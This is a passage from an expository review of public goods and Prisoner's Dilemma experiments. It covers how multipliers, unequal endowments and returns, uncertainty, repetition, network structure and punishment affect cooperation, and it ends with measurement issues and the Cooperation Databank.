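Amir, Rand and Gal (2012), in *Economic Games on the Internet*, studied much smaller sums. They assigned 756 MTurk workers to one of four games, either for a fixed $0.40 or with the chance to earn up to $1 more. In the public goods game, which also had groups of four and m = 0.5, real stakes had no clear effect, and people gave 67.7% on average across the two versions. In the dictator game, where one person divides money with a passive stranger, real stakes lowered the average gift from 43.8% to 33.2%, possibly because each unit given there costs the giver a full unit and adds nothing to the total.

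The MTurk workers had an endowment of only 40 cents but gave about twice as large a share as the Cape Town students. The difference may not be due to stakes, because the two groups also differed in age, country and setting, and stakes made little difference within either experiment. Similarly, according to *Rethinking spontaneous giving*, earlier research found about the same cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma online as in a laboratory with stakes ten times as large.

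Much larger sums may change behaviour more. *Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes* (2021) describes an experiment in which 516 people decided what share of a €5, €100 or €1,000 lottery prize they would give to charity if they won. People promised a smaller share of larger prizes, but still about 20% of €1,000. The number who promised half hardly changed, while promises of the whole prize disappeared. Giving to charity isn't a social dilemma, so this is only indirect evidence, but full contributions might also become rarer in a public goods game played for hundreds of euros.

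None of these experiments varied the return along with the stakes, so it is unclear whether people pay more attention to the multiplier when more money depends on it. When Struwe and colleagues halved the endowment at m = 0.8, the share people gave didn't clearly change.

### When the richer players lose

Dividing the same money unequally can change the dilemma itself. Suppose four players have endowments of 30, 30, 10 and 10.

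| | Each richer player ends with | Each poorer player ends with | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody contributes | 30 | 10 | 80 |
| m = 0.5, everyone contributes everything | 40 | 40 | 160 |
| m = 0.35, everyone contributes everything | 28 | 28 | 112 |
| m = 0.35, everyone contributes 10 | 34 | 14 | 96 |

At m = 0.5, everyone gains from full cooperation. At m = 0.35, full cooperation still raises the group's total from 80 to 112, but the richer players lose 2 each. A richer player loses 0.65 on each of the 30 units they contribute, or 19.5 in total, and receives 17.5 from the others' contributions. Keeping everything is still dominant for all four players, but full cooperation no longer makes everyone better off, so the game no longer meets the second part of Dawes's definition.

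A player gains from full cooperation only if m exceeds that player's share of the group's money. With equal endowments, this share is 1/n, the usual lower limit on m. Here each richer player holds 30 of the 80 units, so m must exceed 0.375 for them to gain. When m is between 0.25 and 0.375, contributions increase the group's total, but full cooperation costs the richer players money. The benefit-to-cost ratio doesn't show this conflict because it is the same for every player, about 1.6 at m = 0.35.

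All four players can gain at m = 0.35 if the richer ones keep some of their money. If everyone contributes 10, each player gains 4, but the group's total rises by only 16, compared with 32 when everyone contributes everything. If the poorer players contribute everything, the richer ones can contribute up to 23.3 each without losing money. The group therefore has to agree on how much each player should give, and its members have to resist the temptation to keep everything. At m = 0.5, the richer players also gain from full cooperation, although the poorer ones gain three times as much.

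### How people contribute when endowments differ

Experiments have produced mixed results on whether unequal endowments reduce giving. *Enforcement of Contribution Norms in Public Good Games with Heterogeneous Populations* (Reuben and Riedl, 2013) lists three experiments that found lower contributions (including Cherry, Kroll and Shogren, 2005), two that found higher ones and two that found no difference. Zelmer's analysis pointed to lower contributions.

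Reuben and Riedl ran their own experiment with groups of three that stayed together for ten rounds at m = 0.5. In equal groups, everyone had 20 points a round and gave 4.2 on average. In unequal groups, one member had 40 points and gave 9.1, while the other two had 20 and gave 7.5 each. Contributions fell over time in both kinds of group. Inequality didn't reduce giving here, but there were only six or seven groups of each kind.

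In other groups, members could pay 1 point after each round to take 3 points away from another member. With this option, the richer member in the unequal groups gave 28.3 points on average and the poorer ones 15.4. The pattern of punishments suggests that richer and poorer members both enforced a rule that the richer member should give about twice as much.

The richer members gained nothing from this rule. They held half of their group's 80 points, and m was 0.5, the lowest value at which they don't lose points under full cooperation. If each poorer member gives 10 and the richer member gives 20, the pool holds 40 and returns 20 to each person, so the richer member breaks even and each poorer member gains 10. Many groups still came close to the rule, so people don't always resist an arrangement that benefits only the others. When the researchers limited everyone's contribution to 20 points,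 richer and poorer members gave almost the same amount, 15.3 and 15.7 points.

### What people consider fair

Reuben and Riedl also asked 225 students who had not played the game what each member should contribute. They first let respondents name any contributions, then asked what two members should give if the third gave less than the maximum. The table shows the answers, with a dash where a rule would require equal contributions anyway.

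| Group | Everyone should give the maximum | Equal contributions | In proportion to endowments or returns | Contributions that equalise earnings | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 59% | 74% | – | – | 26% |
| One member has 40 points but can give only 20 | 50% | 32% | 24% | 14% | 30% |
| One member has 40 points and can give them all | 39% | 12% | 36% | 26% | 26% |
| One member has a return of 0.75 instead of 0.5 | 31% | 16% | 24% | 29% | 31% |

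The first column of percentages comes from the first question, and the other columns come from the later questions. Most people agreed about equal groups, where equal contributions also lead to equal earnings. In the unequal groups, no rule had majority support once one member gave less than the maximum. When endowments differed, the most popular rule was to contribute in proportion to endowment, provided the richer member could give everything. Opinions were most divided when returns differed.

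The respondents had nothing at stake, so their views weren't biased towards rules that would benefit them. Actual group members may disagree more.

### Giving the higher multiplier to the richer player

The effect of unequal endowments also depends on whose contributions are most productive. Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019), in *Social dilemmas among unequals*, had pairs of MTurk workers play at least 20 rounds. The experimenter multiplied each player's contribution by that player's own factor and split the result equally between them. About 40 pairs played each of the five versions. In the next table, the richer player comes first where endowments differ, and the last two columns show what the players would gain in a round if both gave everything.

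| Version | Endowments | Multipliers | First player's gain | Second player's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50, 50 | 1.6, 1.6 | 30 | 30 |
| Unequal endowments | 75, 25 | 1.6, 1.6 | 5 | 55 |
| Unequal multipliers | 50, 50 | 1.9, 1.3 | 30 | 30 |
| Higher multiplier for the richer player | 75, 25 | 1.9, 1.3 | 12.5 | 62.5 |
| Higher multiplier for the poorer player | 75, 25 | 1.3, 1.9 | −2.5 | 47.5 |

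Pairs produced the largest total gain when the richer player had the higher multiplier. Most of these richer players gave the same share of their endowment as their partner did, even though this meant giving three times as much money. When the poorer player had the higher multiplier, the richer player gave a much smaller share and cooperation broke down.

The last row helps explain why. Full cooperation increases the pair's total by 45 but leaves the richer player 2.5 worse off, the same kind of conflict as in the four-player example. In about one in eight rounds of this version, both players gave exactly 25 tokens, which was all the poorer player had. Each player then gained 15, so matching amounts instead of shares divided the benefit equally but left most of the richer player's money unused.

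Richer players also had less incentive to give in this version because their contributions achieved less. Each token they gave cost them 0.35 and earned their partner 0.65, a B of about 1.9. With the higher multiplier, it would have cost them only 0.05 and earned their partner 0.95, a B of 19. But a low B can't fully explain the effects of inequality. When only endowments were unequal, B was 4 for both players, as under full equality, yet both gave a smaller share than equal players did.

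### Different returns from the same pool

Unequal returns can reduce giving even when the group's total return stays the same. In *Heterogeneous Reactions to Heterogeneity in Returns from Public Goods*, Fischbacher, Schudy and Teyssier (2012) tested 228 people in Germany in groups of four and gave each person 20 points. In one game, every member received 0.4 points for each point contributed. In others, two members received 0.5 and two received 0.3, so each contributed point still returned 1.6 points to the group.

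Each person stated how much they would give with the high return, with the low return, and without knowing which they had. They later filled in contribution tables for the same situations. Nobody saw any results until the end.

| Own return | Net cost of a point | Others' total gain | B | Average contribution | Average table entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, the same for everyone | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 8.36 | 5.81 |
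| 0.5, in an unequal group | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 8.59 | 6.31 |
| 0.3, in an unequal group | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 4.67 | 5.10 |
| 0.3 or 0.5, unknown | 0.6 on average | 1.2 on average | 2.0 | 6.29 | 5.45 |

People gave much less when their own return was 0.3 than when everyone's was 0.4, but hardly more when it was 0.5. Across the 0.3 and 0.5 returns, they gave an average of 6.63 points, about a fifth less than when everyone had 0.4. Raising one person's return while lowering another's therefore reduced total giving.

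The large difference between returns of 0.3 and 0.5 is hard to explain by B, which rises only from 1.9 to 2.2. People may have responded to the cost of giving, or thought those who benefit more should contribute more. Members with the high return would have to give 7/3 as much as the others for everyone to earn the same. Participants also considered both returns together, which made the contrast easy to notice.

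The contribution tables changed much less, with an average entry of 5.70 in the unequal groups and 5.81 in the equal groups. Fischbacher and colleagues conclude that unequal returns mainly make people more pessimistic about what others will give. When there are several ideas of a fair contribution, people find it harder to predict which one others will follow. This explanation fits the results, but it is inferred from the gap between the two kinds of decision rather than from a direct measure of beliefs.

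Individual reactions varied. About a third of the conditional cooperators filled in the same table whatever their return, while 17% gave more with the high return and less with the low one. Others responded to only one of the returns, or in the same direction to both. Fischbacher and colleagues suggest that different people compare themselves with different group members. Someone who compares themselves only with the other person with the same return has little reason to change their contribution.

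Reuben and Riedl instead raised one member's return from 0.5 to 0.75 and left the other two at 0.5. Without punishment, the member with the high return gave 9.9 of 20 points and the others 8.6, compared with 4.2 in groups where everyone's return was 0.5. With only seven groups of each kind, this is weak evidence that the higher return increased giving.

When members could punish each other, contributions were lower in these unequal groups than in equal ones, at 14.6 and 12.2 points compared with 16.2. A higher return for one member can increase what the group stands to gain, but it may also have made it harder to agree on how much each member should give. In groups that didn't reach full cooperation, members with the high return punished as though everyone should give the same. The others punished as though the high-return member should give twice as much, which would equalise earnings. The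 estimate for these other members changed when the researchers included all the groups, so the extent of the disagreement is uncertain.

### Choosing between an efficient pool and an equal one

People sometimes have to choose which public good to support. Suppose one pool returns 0.4 to each of four members for every unit contributed, while another returns 0.7 to two members and 0.3 to the other two. The second pool returns more in total for each unit, 2 instead of 1.6, but the two members who receive 0.3 would each get more from the first.

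*Equality and efficiency shape cooperation in multiple-public-goods provision problems* reports five experiments, with 900 participants in total, on choices of this kind. In the first, people contributed more to the more efficient pool, and more to a pool with equal returns than to one with unequal returns. In the next three, the unequal pool was more efficient. People who would benefit most from it favoured it, while those who would benefit least largely ignored its efficiency and preferred the equal pool. Participants also expected others to behave this way.

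In the fifth experiment, uninvolved people also predicted this pattern. But they considered it more appropriate to support the equal pool, regardless of a person's position. Raising the return of an unequal pool may therefore attract contributions mainly from those who benefit most, and even they may be acting against what outsiders consider appropriate.

### Uncertain returns

In many real dilemmas, people have to contribute before they know how much good it will do. *Common-Value Public Goods and Informational Social Dilemmas* (Cox and Stoddard, 2018) reviews experiments on how this uncertainty affects contributions and finds mixed results. An uncertain return reduces contributions in some experiments, while in others it makes no difference or its effect depends on the size of the possible returns or the order in which people play the games. In the experiment by Fischbacher and colleagues,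 not knowing one's own return lowered contributions only slightly, from 6.63 to 6.29 points.

Cox and Stoddard also tested whether people would honestly share information about the return. Groups of three played ten rounds, and each person could give or keep a single token. The return was either 1.1 or 0, with equal probability. Each player received a private hint that was correct 80% of the time, and could then send the others a message of "high" or "low".

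Most messages were truthful, even though a selfish player has a reason to send "high" every time, since this may persuade the others to give. The messages also influenced contributions. Many players gave when at least two of their three pieces of information (their own hint and the two messages) were favourable. If all three are truthful but only two are favourable, the expected return is 0.88, so giving still costs money on average. The expected return rises above 1 only when all three are favourable. Players lied more when the hints were less accurate, or when the possible returns were 0.3 and 0.8, which meant that other people's contributions always helped them. In these cases, communication did less to improve their decisions.

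Innocenti and Rohde (2025), in *Selective exposure reduces voluntary contributions*, studied single decisions by 4,187 people from the general population in Germany. Each participant had €10 and was in a group of four, and the researchers paid 200 participants according to the result. The return was either 0.5 or 0.1. The chance of the higher return was 25%, 50% or 75%, so the expected return was 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4.

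About a quarter of participants knew only these odds when they decided how much to give. They gave €6.94 on average, and the amount didn't differ reliably between the three odds, even though the expected return doubled from the lowest to the highest. At the lowest odds, a contribution reduced the group's expected total. This agrees with Struwe and colleagues' finding that a higher return has little effect on single decisions, although people may also find probabilities harder to use than a known return.

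The other participants could consult one of two information sources before deciding. One sometimes reported a low return when the true return was high, and the other sometimes reported a high return when the true return was low. Most people chose the first, so they often received bad news, and average contributions among everyone with access to information fell to €6.13.

Participants did respond to news about the return. Among those who chose the first source, people who learned that the return was definitely 0.5 gave €7.62, while those who received a "low" report gave €5.82. Chance determined which report they got, so the news probably caused the difference. A higher return can therefore raise giving in a single decision when people receive clear news of it, even if better odds of a high return do not.

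Some people used the other source and learned that the return was definitely 0.1. They still gave €5.79 on average, although each euro they contributed returned only 40 cents to the whole group. Concern for the group's total earnings can't explain these gifts, so they probably reflect habit, the pleasure of giving or a misunderstanding of the game.

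## The multiplier in repeated play and evolving populations

A selfish person who plays the transfer game once keeps everything, whether the multiplier is 2 or 10. If the same two people may play again, a player who keeps the money may lose the partner's future gifts, which are worth more when the multiplier is higher. A higher multiplier can therefore make cooperation more profitable than keeping the money, even for someone who cares only about their own earnings.

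### The threat of permanent defection

Suppose that after every round there is a fixed chance, δ, of another round with the same partner. Both players follow a strategy called Grim. They transfer everything until someone keeps their money, and keep everything in every round after that.

With e = 10 and k = 2, a player who keeps the money while the partner transfers gets 30 instead of 20, a gain of 10. Both players then keep their money in every later round, so the player gets 10 instead of 20 each time. If δ is the probability of another round, the expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ). When δ is 0.5, that is one round, and the expected loss equals the gain. When δ is above 0.5, a selfish player does better by transferring.

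The same reasoning works for any Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players who always cooperate can each expect R/(1 − δ) in total. A player who defects gets T once and P from then on, which comes to T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

In the transfer game, T − R is e and T − P is ke, so the threshold is 1/k regardless of the endowment e. With k = 10 and an endowment of 10, keeping the money gains a player 10 but costs them 90 in each later round, so a one-in-ten chance of another round is enough.

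In the public goods game, a member who keeps everything while the others contribute everything gains (1 − m)e. T − P is (n − 1)me, the return on what the others contributed. Dividing the first by the second gives the threshold, (1 − m)/((n − 1)m), or 1/B, where B is the benefit-to-cost ratio. For four players, the threshold is 0.5 at m = 0.4 and 0.083 at m = 0.8.

The threat works only if nobody knows which round will be the last. In a known last round, selfish players keep everything because no later rounds depend on what they do. They then have nothing to lose by keeping everything in the round before, and so on back to the first. If everyone is selfish and knows that everyone else is, a game of exactly ten rounds should produce no contributions, whatever the return on contributions.

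### Why cooperation is still uncertain

Above the threshold, Grim is a good reply to Grim. But keeping everything is the best reply to someone who will keep everything, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium however large k and δ are. Players therefore have to judge which strategy their partner is following.

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, describe a stricter test called risk dominance. Cooperation passes this test if Grim does at least as well as permanent defection against a partner who is equally likely to play either strategy. In the transfer game, this requires δ to be at least 2/(k + 1). The table also shows how confident a player needs to be that the partner follows Grim when δ is 0.75.

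| k | Lowest δ for cooperation to be an equilibrium | Lowest δ for cooperation to be risk dominant | Chance of a Grim partner needed at δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 17% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 8% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 4% |

In a single game, someone who dislikes inequality in the way Fehr and Schmidt describe will give only if they are at least 50% confident that their partner will too, however large the multiplier k is. In the repeated game, the confidence a selfish player needs to cooperate falls towards zero as k rises, because they lose only one endowment if their partner doesn't cooperate but gain (k − 1)e in every round if their partner does.

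### Experiments with an uncertain ending

Experimenters make the ending uncertain by stopping the game after each round with a probability that participants know. Dal Bó and Fréchette combined data from 15 papers on the Prisoner's Dilemma, with 2,415 people and 32 combinations of payoffs and δ. Participants played several repeated games and kept the same partner throughout each one. The table shows how many cooperated in the first round of a repeated game.

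| Repeated game | Cooperation not an equilibrium | Cooperation an equilibrium | Cooperation risk dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 34% | 51% | 54% |
| Seventh | 14% | 49% | 56% |
| Fifteenth | 17% | 53% | 63% |

People cooperated more in games where cooperation was an equilibrium, and the difference grew with experience, mainly because they stopped cooperating in the other games. But about half of them still defected when cooperation was an equilibrium.

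With experience, people's cooperation also depended more on δ. For payoffs equivalent to a transfer game with k = 3, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate cooperation in the first repeated game at 49% when δ is 0.105 and 62% when it is 0.895. By the fifteenth game, the estimates are 20% and 81%. The theoretical threshold at k = 3 is 0.33, which lies between these two values of δ.

Their estimates also give a rough idea of the multiplier's effect. Raising k from 2 to 10 lowers the normalised gain and loss from 1 to 0.11 each. If their average effects apply to the transfer game, first-round cooperation would rise by about 12 percentage points in the first repeated game, 18 in the seventh and 27 in the fifteenth. The 12-point estimate, for inexperienced players, is close to the response in single-decision experiments, so the extra effect of repetition may appear only once people have learned how the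 game works.

A larger multiplier seems to help even after cooperation has passed both theoretical tests. Two experiments used δ = 0.875, with payoffs equivalent to k = 4 in one and k = 1.5 in the other. Cooperation is risk dominant in both, but in the seventh repeated game 86% of people cooperated at k = 4 and only about a third at k = 1.5. The experiments were run separately, with 48 and 20 participants respectively, so other differences may have contributed. Across all the data, though, Dal Bó and Fréchette found high cooperation only where players would benefit from cooperating even if they were quite unsure that their partners would do the same.

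The evidence from groups is less favourable to the theory. *An Experimental Study of Finitely and Infinitely Repeated Linear Public Goods Games* (Lugovskyy, Puzzello and colleagues, 2017) compared public goods games that had a known last round with games that ended at random. Participants contributed more when the return was higher. As they played more games, their last-round contributions fell much more when they knew the round was the last. Overall contributions did not differ consistently between the two kinds of game, although the theory predicts that selfish players will contribute nothing when the ending is known. People evidently consider the future when they know when the game will end, but the return may affect their contributions for reasons that have little to do with whether δ exceeds 1/B.

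Part of the reason may be that the threat cannot be aimed at one member of a group. *Evolution of conditional cooperation under multilevel selection* (Zhang and Perc, 2016) explains that a member who stops contributing to punish a free rider also hurts everyone who cooperated. The others may also mistake the punishment for free riding and stop contributing themselves. Both problems are less serious in a pair, because there is only one person to punish.

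### Populations in which successful behaviour spreads

In evolutionary models, each individual follows a strategy and need not think ahead. Strategies that earn more become more common, because successful individuals have more offspring or others imitate them.

Suppose individuals meet in random groups of five, cooperators contribute 1 unit each, and the pool is multiplied by r = 3. When 60% of the population cooperates, an average of 2.4 of the other four members contribute. A defector then earns 3 × 2.4/5 = 1.44, and a cooperator earns 3 × 3.4/5 − 1 = 1.04, which is 0.4 less. If only 10% cooperate, both earn much less, but the cooperator still earns 0.4 less than the defector.

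In a well-mixed population, cooperators and defectors have the same number of cooperators among their co-players on average, so their average payoffs differ only by the net cost of a cooperator's own contribution, 1 − r/n. Whenever r is below n, defectors therefore earn more and cooperators eventually disappear. In groups of five, raising r from 3 to 4.5 cuts the cooperators' disadvantage from 0.4 to 0.1, which slows their decline but doesn't stop it. Everyone ends up earning nothing, although each would have earned r − 1 if all had cooperated.

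Cooperators can survive if they receive more than an average share of other cooperators' gifts. *Five rules for the evolution of cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) describes five ways this can happen. Each leads to a minimum value for b/c, the benefit of a cooperative act to the recipient divided by its cost to the giver. In the transfer game, b/c is k.

| Mechanism | b/c must exceed | Example |
|---|---|---|
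| Kin selection: individuals help relatives | 1 / the probability of sharing a gene | 2 for siblings, 8 for cousins |
| Direct reciprocity: the same pair meet again | 1 / the chance of another encounter | 4 if the chance is 0.25 |
| Indirect reciprocity: helpful individuals earn a good reputation | 1 / the chance of knowing someone's reputation | 2 if the chance is 0.5 |
| Network reciprocity: individuals interact only with neighbours | The average number of neighbours | 4 for four neighbours |
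| Group selection: successful groups grow and split | 1 + maximum group size / number of groups | 1.5 for 20 groups of up to 10 |

The condition for kin selection has the same form as the altruist's threshold in a single transfer game, with relatedness in place of the weight a that the altruist puts on the partner's money.

Direct reciprocity gives the same threshold as Grim. Nowak compares individuals who always defect with tit-for-tat players, who cooperate first and then copy their partner's last move. Let b = 2, c = 1 and the chance of another encounter, δ, be 0.75, so that a pair can expect to meet four times. Two tit-for-tat players each gain 1 per meeting, or 4 each in total. A defector who meets a tit-for-tat player gains 2 once and nothing afterwards, so defectors can't invade a population of tit-for-tat players. In general, they can't invade when (b − c)/(1 − δ) exceeds b, which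 is true when δ is greater than c/b.

This condition protects existing cooperation but doesn't get it started. A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors loses 1 against each partner, while defectors lose nothing against each other. With these numbers, tit-for-tat spreads only once it makes up more than a third of the population, the same 33% that appears in the earlier table for k = 2. With b/c = 10, the threshold would be below 4%.

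Tit-for-tat also does badly when players make mistakes, because one accidental defection starts a long series of retaliations. A more generous version forgives a defection with probability 1 − c/b. It forgives more often as the multiplier grows, from half of all defections when b/c is 2 to nine tenths when b/c is 10.

Conditional strategies can also evolve in larger groups, provided the groups compete. Zhang and Perc simulated 400 individuals in groups of 20, who could base their contributions on the group's average. Contributions started at half the endowment, fell below 10% within about 20 generations and then recovered to about 80%. The strategy that took over was to give nothing when others gave little and the full endowment when everyone else gave theirs. Individuals who gave exactly the average did poorly because a few unconditional givers were enough to make them contribute, and free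 riders then exploited them. When individuals could use only unconditional strategies, contributions stayed near zero.

### Cooperators with fixed neighbours

Physicists often study the public goods game on a square lattice, a grid on which each player has four neighbours. Each player belongs to five groups of five, one centred on the player and one on each neighbour. Players sometimes adopt a neighbour's strategy, and are more likely to if the neighbour earns more. Cooperators can then form clusters. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (Perc, Jordan and colleagues, 2017) explains that cooperators inside a cluster are surrounded by other cooperators, so defectors can't exploit them.

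Clustering lowers the multiplier, r, that cooperators need to survive. In a well-mixed population, r must exceed 5. *Impact of critical mass on the evolution of cooperation* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2010) reports that defectors take over the whole lattice when r is below 3.5. Somewhat above that level, cooperators can survive alongside defectors, even though each contribution still returns less to the giver than they put in. The exact threshold depends on how strictly players copy the more successful strategy.

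Nowak's network condition makes a similar prediction for games between neighbours. Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) tested it on people in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*. They arranged participants in a ring and connected each to two, four or six neighbours. Cooperating cost 10 points per neighbour and gave each neighbour 20, 40 or 60 points, so b/c was 2, 4 or 6. Participants made one choice for all their neighbours, then saw what each neighbour had chosen and earned.

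In the first experiment, 109 Yale University students played 50 rounds with two neighbours and b/c = 6. Cooperation stayed high when people kept the same neighbours and declined when the researchers shuffled everyone's position each round. The second experiment, with 1,163 MTurk workers, lasted 15 rounds and tested all nine combinations of b/c and number of neighbours. Cooperation stabilised in the second half of the game in the three combinations where b/c exceeded the number of neighbours, but kept falling in the other six.

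Clusters of cooperators formed only when the condition held. When it did, people whose neighbours all cooperated switched to defection 5.1% of the time, compared with 14.1% in the other combinations. The three combinations that met the condition also had a higher average b/c, which might have explained the result. When Rand and colleagues adjusted for this, cooperation in the last round was still higher where the condition held, but the difference was only just significant.

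The condition may also explain why earlier experiments found no benefit from fixed networks. For example, one used b/c = 3 with four neighbours, and another used b/c = 2 with an average of 3.25 neighbours.

It is less clear why the condition works for people. The theory assumes that individuals imitate more successful neighbours, but Dercole, Della Rossa and Piccardi (2019), in *Direct reciprocity and model-predictive rationality explain network reciprocity over social ties*, point out that such imitation did not emerge in experiments. Rand and colleagues suggest that people may instead cooperate as long as it doesn't leave them worse off than if nobody cooperated. When b/c exceeds the number of neighbours, a cooperator needs only one cooperating neighbour to come out ahead. With two neighbours and b/c = 4, cooperating costs 20 points and one cooperating neighbour provides 40. With six neighbours,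 it costs 60, so one cooperating neighbour no longer covers the cost. People who decide this way would behave as the condition predicts without imitating anyone.

### When the multiplier depends on how many cooperate

All these conditions assume a fixed multiplier. In Hauert and McAvoy's model, the multiplier changes with the number of contributors, and two games that pay the same under full cooperation can have very different results. In the earlier example, four players each contributed 10 or nothing, and the multiplier rose from 1 to 3 as more of them contributed. The table compares that game with one in which the multiplier falls in equal steps from 5 for a single contributor to 3 for four. If all four contribute, each earns 30 in either game.

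| Other members who contribute | Gain from contributing, rising multiplier | Gain from contributing, falling multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7.5 | +2.5 |
| 1 | −4.2 | −0.8 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −4.2 |
| 3 | +2.5 | −7.5 |

With a rising multiplier, a player gains by contributing only if all three others contribute. In a well-mixed population, cooperation spreads to everyone above a tipping point of 75% cooperators and dies out below it. With a falling multiplier, a player gains by contributing only if nobody else does, so cooperators do well when they are rare, and the population settles at 25% cooperators. Hauert and McAvoy describe the rising multiplier as an economy of scale and the falling one as diminishing returns.

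Raising the multiplier in the first game would lower the tipping point, but might not increase cooperation in a population still below it. In the second game, a higher multiplier would gradually increase the share of cooperators. In the linear game, by contrast, a higher r does not change the outcome in a well-mixed population until r reaches n.

Szolnoki and Perc studied an extreme case on the lattice, in which the pool yields its full benefit if enough members cooperate and nothing otherwise. With groups of 25 and r = 15, they compared thresholds of 2, 17 and 22 cooperators. At a threshold of 2, a modest share of cooperators survived, because additional cooperators added nothing and clustering gave no advantage. At 17, clusters of cooperators grew and took over most of the lattice. At 22, cooperators soon died out because most were in groups that fell short of the threshold.

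A threshold of 17 is hard to reach, but 17 contributors produce as much as 25 would in the linear game. This extra output can't be the whole explanation, because a threshold of 2 provides an even larger boost and led to less cooperation. In these simulations, cooperators did best when they depended on each other enough to cluster, but not so much that a few defectors could ruin the group. People may not behave this way. In the experiment by Pereda and colleagues, which had a different payoff rule and no lattice, changing the critical mass made no difference.

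### Punishing free riders

When group members can pay to punish a free rider, as in Reuben and Riedl's experiment, they don't have to withdraw their own contributions, which would hurt everyone. But punishment uses up money that the punisher and the punished person could have kept. Earlier studies disagreed about whether punishment leaves groups better off.

Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, studied how the effect of punishment on welfare depends on the design of the game. They varied 14 features at once, including group size (2 to 20), the number of rounds (1 to 30), the return (0.06 to 0.7) and whether members could chat. They ran games in pairs that were identical except that only one allowed punishment. The study covered 360 versions of the game and 7,100 people. The researchers used 320 versions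 to look for patterns and the other 40, each repeated 8 to 12 times, to test those patterns.

Punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of the endowment in the first set and from 74% to 82% in the second. But it lowered average welfare from 0.71 to 0.63 in the first set and from 0.72 to 0.68 in the second, on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everyone contributes everything. The second decrease in welfare could be due to chance.

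The effect of punishment varied widely around these averages. In the first set, punishment raised welfare by 43% in the most favourable group of similar games, from 0.56 to 0.80, and lowered it by 44% in the least favourable, from 0.78 to 0.44. For the repeated games in the second set, which give more reliable estimates, the effect ranged from a 29% increase to a 44% decrease.

A statistical model trained on the first set explained about half of the variation in how well groups with punishment did in the second. None of 553 human forecasters, including 53 academics, did better. To find out which features mattered most, the researchers scrambled them one at a time and measured how much the model's error increased. The error rose by 60% when they scrambled whether members could communicate, and by 18% for the next most important feature, whether the money started in the pool or in private accounts.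 Longer games made punishment more effective only when members could communicate.

A higher return consistently made punishment more beneficial, but the effect was too small to improve the model's predictions noticeably. The return could still have had a large effect on cooperation, because the model's inputs already included how well each group did without punishment, which would reflect any benefit from a higher return. The result suggests that a group considering punishment would learn more from asking whether its members can talk to each other than from calculating the return on their contributions.

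## The games as a measure of cooperation among strangers

Researchers also use these games to measure how cooperative people are, for example to compare men with women or one country with another. Capraro calls the one-shot anonymous Prisoner's Dilemma "the standard measure of cooperative behavior among strangers". But research teams choose their own multipliers, and that choice affects the results.

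### A standard protocol

Capraro's 31 online studies of the transfer game followed the usual protocol. Two anonymous strangers learn the endowment and the multiplier, then answer the comprehension questions. Each decides how much to send without knowing what the other chose, and the researchers pay both based on the two decisions. The multiplier ranged from 1.1 to 10 across the studies.

A person's score is the share of the endowment they sent. Someone who sends 3 of 10 cents scores 0.3, and in the all-or-nothing versions everyone scores 0 or 1. Anonymity keeps reputation out of the decision. The comprehension questions make it less likely that a transfer is a mistake, and because the payments are real, a transfer costs the sender money.

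The 31 studies produced 10,951 decisions from 7,322 people. About a third of the decisions therefore came from people who had played the game before. Capraro identified repeat participants by their IP addresses and worker IDs, and kept only their first decision for the main comparison.

On average, women sent 49.7% of their endowment and men sent 45.2%. Comparing men and women within each study and then combining the studies gives a gap of 3.6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 5.7. The multiplier is unlikely to explain this gap, since men and women in the same study played the same games. The averages are harder to interpret because they depend on the mix of multipliers across the games.

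The gap between men and women is also no larger than the effect of a modest change in the multiplier, k. In the single-decision transfer game of Capraro and colleagues, each increase of 1 in k raised the average transfer by about 2.4% of the endowment. If one team had tested only women at k = 2 and another only men at k = 4, comparing their results would probably have shown no difference between men and women.

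### Floors and ceilings

With some multipliers, people who value a stranger's money differently make the same choice. Suppose the residents of three towns put a weight of 0, 0.3 or 0.6 on a stranger's money, and transfer everything if that weight is greater than 1/k, where k is the multiplier.

| | Town A | Town B | Town C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents with a weight of 0 | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| Residents with a weight of 0.3 | 40% | 20% | 70% |
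| Residents with a weight of 0.6 | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Cooperation at k = 1.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cooperation at k = 2 | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Cooperation at k = 5 | 70% | 70% | 90% |

At k = 1.1, only people with a weight above 0.91 would give, so all three towns appear completely selfish, which researchers call a floor effect. At k = 5, a weight above 0.2 is enough, so everyone who cares about strangers at all gives everything. Towns A and B then have the same score, although more people in B care a lot. This is a ceiling effect, because the game can't measure any concern beyond what it takes to give.

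The ranking of the towns also changes, with town B the most cooperative at k = 2 and town C at k = 5. Subtracting a fixed number of points for the higher multiplier wouldn't correct this, because the multiplier affects cooperation more in some towns than in others.

Real people don't have such sharp thresholds, and average giving in single decisions changes only gradually with k. Group averages in these games therefore rarely reach either end of the scale, though they can in repeated games. In Nosenzo and colleagues' experiment, groups of four with the low return gave almost nothing in the last round, so nobody could use that round to test whether a rule change discourages giving.

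Individual scores reach the limits much more often. In the transfer game of Capraro and colleagues, about three quarters of people had the highest or lowest possible score. Some of those who sent everything at k = 5 might also have sent everything at k = 2, while others might have sent nothing. A researcher could tell them apart by having each person decide at several multipliers, but people who see several games may respond to the payoffs more strongly than people who see one.

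### Putting different games on one scale

A researcher combining old experiments has to use the payoffs the original teams chose. The main resource for this work is the Cooperation Databank, a collection of experiments coded for each game's payoffs, participants and rules. It holds 2,636 studies from 78 societies, according to the news site Silicon Canals.

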